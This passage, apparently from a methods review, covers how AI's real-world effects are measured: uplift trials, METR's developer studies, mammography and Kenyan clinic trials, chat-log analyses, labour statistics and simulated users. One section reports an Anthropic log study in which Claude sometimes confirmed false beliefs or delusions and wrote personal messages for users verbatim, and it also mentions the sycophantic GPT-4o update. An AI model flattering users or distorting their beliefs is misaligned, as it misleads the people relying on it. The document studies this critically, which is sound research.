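The most demanding guideline is the P value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. It is meant to stop early false results from becoming accepted facts. Suppose researchers run 100 trials, AI has a real effect in ten of them, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. They will find about eight real effects. At the 0.05 threshold, they will also get 4.5 false positives on average, so more than a third of their positive results will be wrong. At 0.005, they will average 0.45 false positives, so about one positive result in 19 will be wrong.

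The price is a sample about 70% larger for the same chance of detecting a real effect:

| Effect to detect | People per group at 0.05 | People per group at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from 6% to 12% | 364 | 614 |
| 0.4 standard deviations | 100 | 169 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 178 | 300 |

The guidelines suggest planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier studies offer no better estimate. A trial of 110 people, the median size in the interviews, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.54 standard deviations or larger at the usual significance threshold, and 0.70 or larger at the strict one. Testing whether AI helps one group more than another, such as novices more than experts, takes about four times as many people as testing the main effect.

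Samples of this size are feasible for an online study but difficult for a laboratory trial. According to the essay published by METR, the biology trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. At the same average cost per participant, a trial with 614 people per group would cost about $15 million, though the real figure would probably be lower because many costs are fixed.

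If a team uses a stricter significance threshold but can't recruit more people, its trial is more likely to miss a real effect. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at a threshold of 0.05 has only about a 50% chance at 0.005. That may be acceptable when testing whether AI makes office workers more productive, where a false positive could waste money. It is harder to accept when testing for a dangerous ability, because missing a real effect could be much worse than a false alarm.

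The guidelines partly allow for this. They permit a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They also call for treating P values as degrees of evidence and reporting the size of the effect with a confidence interval. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. But reporting the interval would help readers of the biology trial, because a regulator who sees only "no significant difference" could miss that the results are compatible with AI more than doubling novices' success rate.

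## Field experiments and observation of AI in use

Participants in an uplift trial work on tasks that researchers set. In a field experiment, people do work they would have done anyway, and researchers decide who may use AI, usually by lottery. In field observation, researchers do not control who uses AI, and they study what happens through logs, incident reports, surveys or official statistics.

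Without random assignment, people's choices about when to use AI can distort comparisons between cases with and without it. Radiologists, for example, may use AI more for straightforward scans, which contain fewer cancers whether or not AI is used. But observation can cover far more people than an experiment and reveal uses that nobody thought to test.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

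*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helps programmers who already know their code well. The 16 developers in the study had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each job would take with and without AI. For each job, a simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

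The researchers, who work for METR, defined the effect of AI as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) - 1

Over 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. At that rate, a job that would take an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes.

Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or completed contributions. AI can raise both without making anyone more productive, because it may write longer code or lead people to split one job into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this by settling the list of jobs before randomly assigning them.

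The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%, so surveying them would have given the wrong direction for the effect. Outside experts made the same mistake, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

To find out why AI slowed people down, the team labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and considered 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing clear on the other ten. Several of the likely causes were specific to the setting, where developers who knew the code thoroughly worked on large, mature projects with strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to other kinds of programming or to later models. The trial randomly assigned 246 tasks but included only 16 developers, so it provides a fair amount of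 evidence about them but much less about developers in general.

### Why the follow-up trial became unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools and recruiting 47 new developers alongside ten of the original ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable estimates of the true effect, because the people and tasks likely to benefit most from AI were often missing from the trial.

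More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten jobs that would each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time on four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI would save 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If the developer withholds from the trial three of the jobs that AI speeds up, the remaining seven would take 14 hours by hand and 13 with AI. The trial would then find a saving of only 7%, even though fair coin flips decided which jobs used AI.

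METR's data show some evidence of this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speed-up across the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Leaving out such tasks would therefore lower the average speed-up.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they did other work while an agent ran.

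Each remedy has drawbacks. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments might persuade enthusiasts to give up AI for a while. Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole trial would stop them from withholding individual tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the comparison would be less precise. Having researchers set the tasks would solve the selection problem but make the trial less realistic. METR has also examined 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code. Transcripts are plentiful and don't require random assignment, but they don't show how long the same work would have taken without the agent.

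### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups in 2021 and 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, an AI system determined whether a scan needed one radiologist or two, and helped them spot suspicious areas. The women had no reason to avoid the trial because it might deny them AI, and their opinions of AI don't affect whether they have cancer.

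| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Later cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = 0.031). The "later cancers" are those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were the trial's main outcome because they include tumours that screening missed and that grew large enough to notice.

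The rate of later cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18, which means anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers aimed to show that AI was not much worse than standard reading, and had set the limit in advance at a 20% increase. The result passed because the top of the interval was below that limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in later years, which the trial did not establish. By the sample-size rule for persuasion trials, reliably detecting a 12% reduction in such a rare outcome would take about 600,000 women per group.

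The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without. At the published rates, about 82 and 93 cancers were diagnosed later in the two groups. The sensitivities of 80.5% and 73.8% then imply that radiologists found about 339 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without. AI support therefore led to about 77 more detections but only about 11 fewer later cancers. Some of the extra tumours would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier could have helped those patients. Others may have been growing too slowly to cause harm. Longer follow-up would help to show how many tumours were of each kind.

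### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Researchers have also tested a language model in ordinary medical care at Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. The tool then shows a green light for no concerns, a yellow light with advice, or a red light with a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

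*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Its authors work for Penda, OpenAI and the county government. Independent physicians read the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When GPT-4.1 graded the notes, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, which shows why model judges should be checked against people. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

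*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial whose main outcome was patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They assigned clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learned something from the tool would still know it when treating patients without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%).

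After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, although the raw rate was slightly higher. One likely reason for the difference is that chance spread the AI and comparison clinicians unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, the AI group treated 1,088 patients and the comparison group 401, while at Pipeline the figures were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted result was not statistically significant, and its interval ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

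Assigning clinicians also makes a trial less precise than its number of patients suggests, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The usual correction divides the number of patients by

1 + (patients per clinician - 1) × correlation between patients of the same clinician

With about 91 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, the divisor is 1.9, so 9,347 patients would provide about as much information as 4,900 independent ones. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare clinical events could take more than 100,000 patients.

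The tool did improve the diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians recorded. The odds that expert reviewers judged one appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had AI. Part of the improvement may have come from fuller notes, which a tool that comments on notes encourages. Clinicians also often disregarded its advice. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, experts rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate or mostly so, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so the tool had little room to improve this outcome.

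Observation at the same clinics helps with questions about uptake. Usage records can show that a tool is sitting unused, though not whether patients recover faster. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined the tool's usage records from February to October 2024 with information from 42 staff. At the time, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in about 60% of visits, according to Korom and colleagues. Before either comparison began, Penda redesigned the tool to run automatically.

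### Counting conversations without reading them

The largest observational studies use developers' own logs. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied OpenAI's consumer product in four steps:

1. They randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards and drew one message from each.
2. A program removed names and other identifying details.
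3. A language model sorted each message into written categories, such as work or non-work, using some of the preceding messages for context.
4. The researchers calculated each category's share and multiplied it by the total number of messages, which OpenAI knows exactly.

No researcher read any of the messages. The estimated share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, when people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages, but at the 2025 volume that is about 50 million a day.

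In a sample of this size, random error is negligible, at about 0.013 percentage points for a share of 1.9%. Errors in classification and gaps in coverage matter more. The sample leaves out people under 18, users who opted out of having their messages used for training, deleted conversations, banned accounts, logged-out users, and business plans. People may be especially likely to delete or withhold conversations relevant to the study of harm.

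The choice of denominator can also change the result. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while an Anthropic study that Chatterji and colleagues cite put it at 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Even if every programming message to ChatGPT were for work, programming would make up only about 15% of its work messages, based on the share of messages that were for work in June 2025. The two products' users therefore do seem to differ, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 4.2% and 33%. Counting messages instead of people also changes the shares. If one programmer sends 91 messages about code and nine parents send one each about other topics, programming accounts for 91% of messages but 10% of users. For some analyses, Chatterji and colleagues therefore took no more than six messages from each user.

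### Looking for harm in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's logs for conversations that could leave people worse at running their own lives. They looked for three dangers: that a user would come to believe something false, hand moral judgements over to the AI, or let it make personal decisions and take actions for them. They call these forms of "disempowerment potential", rather than disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

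The data were 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Failing to correct a wrong statistic would be a mild case of distorting someone's beliefs, and confirming a delusion would be a severe one. Models then grouped descriptions of similar conversations and wrote summaries without exact quotations, so that researchers could learn what happened in the conversations without reading anyone's messages.

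Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health. The rate was less than 1% for conversations about software, which made up about 40% of use. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for people word for word and included instructions on when to send them.

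Some users came back to report the consequences, for example that they regretted sending a message Claude had written. The researchers found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably underestimates, because most people who regret taking advice don't go back and tell the chatbot.

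The rates depend on how accurately the model grades conversations, which is hard to check for rare events. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be errors. The first screening step missed about 10% of the relevant conversations, which lowers the measured rates.

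Chat logs also lack a comparison group. Someone who already believes that their neighbours are spying on them may bring that belief to a chatbot, and the log can't show whether they would have been better off not using it. An experiment could test this, but assigning vulnerable people to a chatbot that confirms their delusions would be unethical.

Users gave the worrying conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, which fits OpenAI's experience with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

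### Logs that developers do not control

OpenAI and Anthropic decide who can study their logs and what to publish. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that the leading developers largely determine what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and which results are published. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised "employee-like" privileges to independent evaluators working inside their companies, but Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication had already begun. They want independent checks to continue after release and to draw on monitoring of incidents and actual use.

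Researchers can get conversations from users instead. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which has almost the same title as OpenAI's study, collected donated conversations from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and sorted them with OpenAI's published categories. The researchers found those categories too coarse for some purposes, because "Seeking Information" covers both interpreting symptoms and celebrity trivia. Since they had the text of the conversations, they could divide the categories further, which readers of OpenAI's totals can't do.

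Another source is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to a chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used 37,845 of these conversations. Outsiders can check work based on public data, but donated logs probably understate the most private uses, because people can choose what to share. Someone may donate a conversation about a rash but keep back one about a failing marriage.

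### Incident reports and the missing denominator

An incident report describes one occasion when something went wrong. Reports can come from users, staff, journalists or the developer, and they are often the first sign of a problem that no test covered. They are a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is:

rate of harm = number of harmful cases / number of uses

Reports of harm cover only some of the harmful cases and usually don't show how often the system was used. Suppose a health chatbot's maker receives 40 reports of wrong doses in March and 80 in June. If conversations rose from one million to four million a month, reports per million fell from 40 to 20. But if users also became less likely to report mistakes, the true rate of wrong doses might have risen. A newspaper article about wrong doses could double the number of reports without any change in the chatbot.

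Comparisons between products have the same problem, since a company that makes reporting easy will seem to have more incidents than one that hides the form. Many cases go unreported because the parent never finds out that the dose was wrong. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, add that incident logs lag behind events and are prone to survivorship bias, so they may miss the experiences of people who gave up on a tool.

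In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI group died or went to hospital, as did 17 in the comparison group, which was nearly the same size. A list of the 14 incidents, without the group sizes or the comparison, would be alarming. The numbers are too small to prove that the tool is safe, but they give no reason to think it caused harm.

In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Kenyan clinician credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. The story is good evidence that the tool can help, but it doesn't show how often the tool helps or how often it distracts a clinician from something else. Measuring either rate would require a count of all the cases in which clinicians used the tool.

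Developers can sometimes work out how often a reported type of incident occurs by searching their logs for more cases, as Anthropic did after its models reached real systems during security tests. Outsiders usually can't do this.

### Employment and other statistics

Some effects appear only across a whole domain, such as a labour market. Researchers can study them with surveys, which are quick and let them ask directly whether people use AI, or with administrative records, such as payroll, tax and hospital data. People's survey answers can be wrong, as the developers in METR's study showed. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) argues that surveys of executives about the return on AI are more likely to capture expectations than actual changes. Administrative records are more reliable about jobs and pay but rarely show who used AI, so researchers often estimate each occupation's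 exposure to AI from the tasks it involves.

A common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in exposed jobs with the change in other jobs. Suppose that after chatbots arrive, employment falls by 6% in exposed jobs and by 2% in the rest:

estimated effect = -6 - (-2) = -4 percentage points

The 2% fall is used to estimate the effect of everything else happening in the economy. The estimate of AI's effect is right only if employment in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI. If exposed jobs would have fallen by 5% anyway, perhaps because higher interest rates hit software companies hardest, the true effect is -1 percentage point. Researchers can check whether employment in the two groups moved together in earlier years, but that doesn't guarantee the pattern would have continued.

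The comparison can also fail if AI affects both groups. Suppose the groups are the same size and employment in each would have fallen by 4% without AI. AI then displaces 2% of workers from exposed jobs, and all of them find work in the other group. Employment falls by 6% in exposed jobs and 2% in the others, as before. The estimate is again -4 points, but AI has only moved workers between the groups, without reducing total employment.

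The best-known recent study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which uses payroll records from the US company ADP. It found that after late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues take this as early evidence that AI is replacing beginners.

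A rival explanation is that US interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just as technology companies were ending a hiring boom, and that companies under pressure tend to stop recruiting juniors first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for shocks that affect a whole company, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. However, companies short of money could still have cut junior programming jobs in particular.

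Humlum and Vestergaard reached a different result for Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked surveys on chatbot use to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. Both results could be correct, because hiring of beginners could fall in one country while the average worker's pay stays stable in another. Both studies predate the agents of 2026, so they provide little evidence about the effect of current systems.

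### Proposals for organised field testing

Most field studies are one-off projects with their own measures, so their results are hard to combine. Three related papers propose a more permanent system. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call for testing hubs where hundreds or thousands of people would use AI over days or weeks. They want random assignment, blinding where possible, realistic scenarios, and records of both what the system produced and what people did next. They acknowledge that such work has a reputation for being slow and expensive, and that the necessary infrastructure doesn't exist.

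*CIRCLE* divides the work into six stages, which it illustrates with a classroom chatbot. Teachers and parents first say what worries them, for example that pupils will stop thinking for themselves. Evaluators turn that worry into behaviour they can observe, such as whether pupils check the chatbot's answers, and then design and run a test. They analyse the results, explain them to the school and continue monitoring. Starting with the school's concerns makes evaluators less likely to measure only what is convenient. But Schwartz and colleagues concede that many teams may not be able to do all this alone.

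In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters describe FRAME, a forum intended to share the cost. Panels of people would work through scenarios remotely while automated scripts ran the same scenarios on the same system. A "metrics hub" would publish figures such as how often people ignore the AI or have to redo its work. A transport company could compare the panel's results with the scripts' results to decide which steps in rerouting passengers still need a human dispatcher.

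Shared scenarios and regular publication would be real improvements, but calling these designs "real-world evaluation" overstates how closely they match ordinary use. Panel members would mostly do scripted tasks in a controlled environment, as in NIST's pilot, instead of their own work with their own money or health at stake. Schwartz and Waters also say that FRAME would not directly measure individual participants, who would instead report on their own experience. The developers in METR's study reported that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. A panel could make the same mistake about whether a tool helps, so answering FRAME's question of whether a tool saves staff time would require timed work and a randomly chosen group without AI.

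### Privacy, and harm that comes before the measurement

Studies of chat logs rely on different kinds of consent. WildChat's users actively agreed to share their conversations. OpenAI left out people who had opted out of training, but it didn't ask the rest for consent to its study. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a Microsoft study, relies on terms of use that permit research on anonymised data. In the survey behind *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47% of respondents had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice and 27% for mental health support, despite clear reservations about chatbot privacy. Consent and anonymity affected which uses of their conversations they found acceptable.

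Automated classification protects users' privacy but makes mistakes harder to find. If researchers may not read the conversations that a model rated as severe, they can't check whether the ratings were right. One solution is to validate the model on conversations from users who have agreed to human review, although those users may differ from others. Privacy also limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they couldn't track how a person's dependence grew over months.

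A more basic drawback of observation after release is that people have to be hurt before anyone can count the injuries. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and one in a million leads to a serious injury. A trial with 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including even one case, while the released product would injure 100 people a day. If the developer took a week to notice, 700 people would be hurt. Releasing to 1% of users first would reduce that to seven, provided the developer could still recognise the pattern from so few cases.

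Slow harms are harder to contain in this way. In Anthropic's user feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential seemed to rise from about May 2025. The rise may have come partly from changes in who gave feedback, but if it was real, it had continued for months before the study made it public in January 2026. Agweyu and colleagues worry that clinicians who lean on AI for years could lose some of their own skill, which a 14-day follow-up can't detect. To measure such a loss, a clinic would have to test how well its staff work without the tool, both before introducing it and at intervals afterwards. The clinic can't measure that baseline once everyone has the tool.

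## Whether cheap tests predict results with people

If a health chatbot's exam score reliably predicted the result of a trial with patients, evaluators could run far fewer trials. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict a later or more realistic result. To check for this, researchers have to run both kinds of test on the same system.

### A medical-advice trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, examined this question with three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and revised them until they agreed on what the patient should do. The five options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the medical conditions that could explain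 each case.

The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned each to one of the models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants chose a course of action for the patient and named the conditions they had considered. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

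When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. For example, if people using the models named a relevant condition in a third of cases, the control group would have done so in about 47%.

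For GPT-4o, the correct answers disappeared in two steps:

| Stage | Share with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the whole scenario | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The 29-point drop between the model alone and the conversation probably occurred because people left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations across the three models, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. In two other conversations, people described the same brain haemorrhage in similar words, but GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of them had said that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about.

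The score fell by at least 31 more points between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those suggestions were correct. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

The participants were imagining an illness. Someone with a real headache knows when it started without rereading a page, but may also be frightened or in a hurry. The loss among real patients could therefore be smaller or larger.

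### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have revealed the problem. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, choosing ones that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. They compared exam scores with user scores for three models in ten scenarios, which made 30 pairs. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30, and higher than their score for choosing an action in 26. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%.

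The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' scores, so they didn't show which scenarios would go badly. If users had always scored 50 points below the exam, an evaluator could have subtracted 50, and the exam would still have been useful despite the large gap. The correlation may have been weak partly because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had six, and a score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of 16 points.

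The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients. They gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short and avoid inventing symptoms. GPT-4o then talked to each model ten times per scenario and answered the same two questions as the participants.

| Average result | Model alone | Simulated patients | Real participants |
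|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced more than half of the drop in naming conditions, so it would have given some warning of that problem, but none about choosing a course of action, where the simulated patients did as well as the models alone.

Simulated patients' scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people found difficult. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing a course of action, real people scored about 10 points higher. The relationship was no stronger for the other two models, and there was none for naming conditions.

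Simulated patients also varied too little, so running one ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patient chose the right action in all ten runs or in none. If ten people each had an independent, even chance of being right, they would all be right or all be wrong only about once in 500 attempts.

### Newer models and trained users

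Newer models have replaced all three models in the trial. Bean and colleagues expect the newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users will do better too. A much larger trial in China, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, could help answer this. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. The trial was designed to compare people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine, the model alone and doctors, according to Veeva's copy of its registration, *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*.

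The format of a cheap test can also distort its result. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) criticise an earlier study which reported that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. In that study, the model had to choose from four lettered options and was kept from asking clarifying questions, limits that users of a health chatbot don't impose. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in exam format and as messages written in the style of a patient. This design can separate the effect of the format from the model's medical knowledge, but it can't show which details real patients would leave out.

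Results may depend as much on the users as on the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with the model got 77.5% right, compared with 32.4% for those without it. Medical students may know which symptoms to report and which suggestions to take seriously, although the cases also differed from those in the British trial. But medical training doesn't guarantee a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

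### NIST's pilot

NIST's ARIA pilot put the same applications through scripted prompts (model testing), red teaming and field testing, so it can show whether these methods agree. Annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot's seven applications. NIST published example risk scores for three combinations of application and task, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
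|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, discussing television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

If the tests with people are more accurate, someone who ran only the scripted prompts would have worried too little about the travel planner and too much about the meal planner.

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how the scores combine. The calculation has four steps:

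1. Convert every answer to the 0–10 scale and combine the answers to each question, using averages or, in field testing only, sometimes medians.
2. Combine the questions into one score for the annotators' labels and another for the testers' own perceptions. This step uses averages, except for field testers' perceptions, where it uses the median.
3. Average the two scores to get a score for each type of testing. Model testing has only the annotators' score, because a script has no perceptions.
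4. Take the highest of the three as the overall score.

For the meal planner, the annotators' score for field testing was 3.56 and the testers' own score was 2.03, for an average of 2.80. Because the last step takes the maximum, neither this average nor the red-teaming score affected the overall result of 6.30.

Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the meal planner's high score in model testing. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not represent what people ask. The first reason can't explain most of the gap, because annotators also labelled the field-testing dialogues and gave them only 3.56. The prompts are a more likely cause. All eight were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including a request for them "the more raw, the better", while field testers asked about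 meals that suited their own diets. Greenberg and colleagues also caution that the high scores came from small samples.

The different types of testing also used different questions. Annotators answered five of the questions for all three, and averaging only those five gives:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| B | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
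| C | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

The disagreement between scripts and people remains for applications A and C, but field testing no longer gives B its highest score. B's published field-testing score depended heavily on the use of the median in step 2. Its testers' perception scores on five questions were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00, with a median of 5.00 and an average of 3.33. Using the average would have reduced B's overall score from 4.29 to 3.55.

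NIST warns against comparing scores between applications, because each did a different task. The meal planner scored 6.30 and the travel planner 2.88, but the meal planner isn't necessarily the riskier product, since respecting an allergy may be harder than recommending a museum. A fair comparison would test both applications on both tasks and include margins of error, which the pilot did not calculate. The perceptions in these three examples came from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers.

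### How researchers build and check simulated users

Simulated users could make scripted tests more realistic at little cost if they behaved like people. The simplest kind, like the simulated patient in the medical trial, is only told to play a role. Researchers can add a description of a particular person, examples of how real people write, and tools for acting on the task.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) simulated people who had played the board game Othello with an AI assistant. The researchers sorted a million descriptions of people into 60 groups and took the most central description from each. The simulated players could look at the board, make moves and consult the assistant. Adding examples of real messages raised the similarity between simulated and real writing styles from 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

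The simulated players were more likely than real participants to name exact squares on the board and less likely to send a message that did only one thing. The researchers therefore tested cause and effect by replaying real participants' messages with changes. A check on writing style alone would have missed these differences. A better check compares how much simulated and real users reveal, how they react to mistakes and how often they succeed.

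*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on τ-bench, a benchmark of 165 tasks in which an agent handles customers' requests. The simulated customers were too cooperative, too alike and rarely frustrated or unclear. They gave agents more favourable feedback than people did, and agents succeeded more often with them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a growing body of research with similar findings.

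If simulated customers make clearer requests than real ones, the test can change which agent looks best. Suppose one agent completes 80% of clear requests and 70% of vague ones, while another completes 85% and 50%. If all the simulated customers are clear, the second agent scores higher, 85% to 80%. If half of real customers are vague, the first agent completes more of their requests, 75% to 67.5%.

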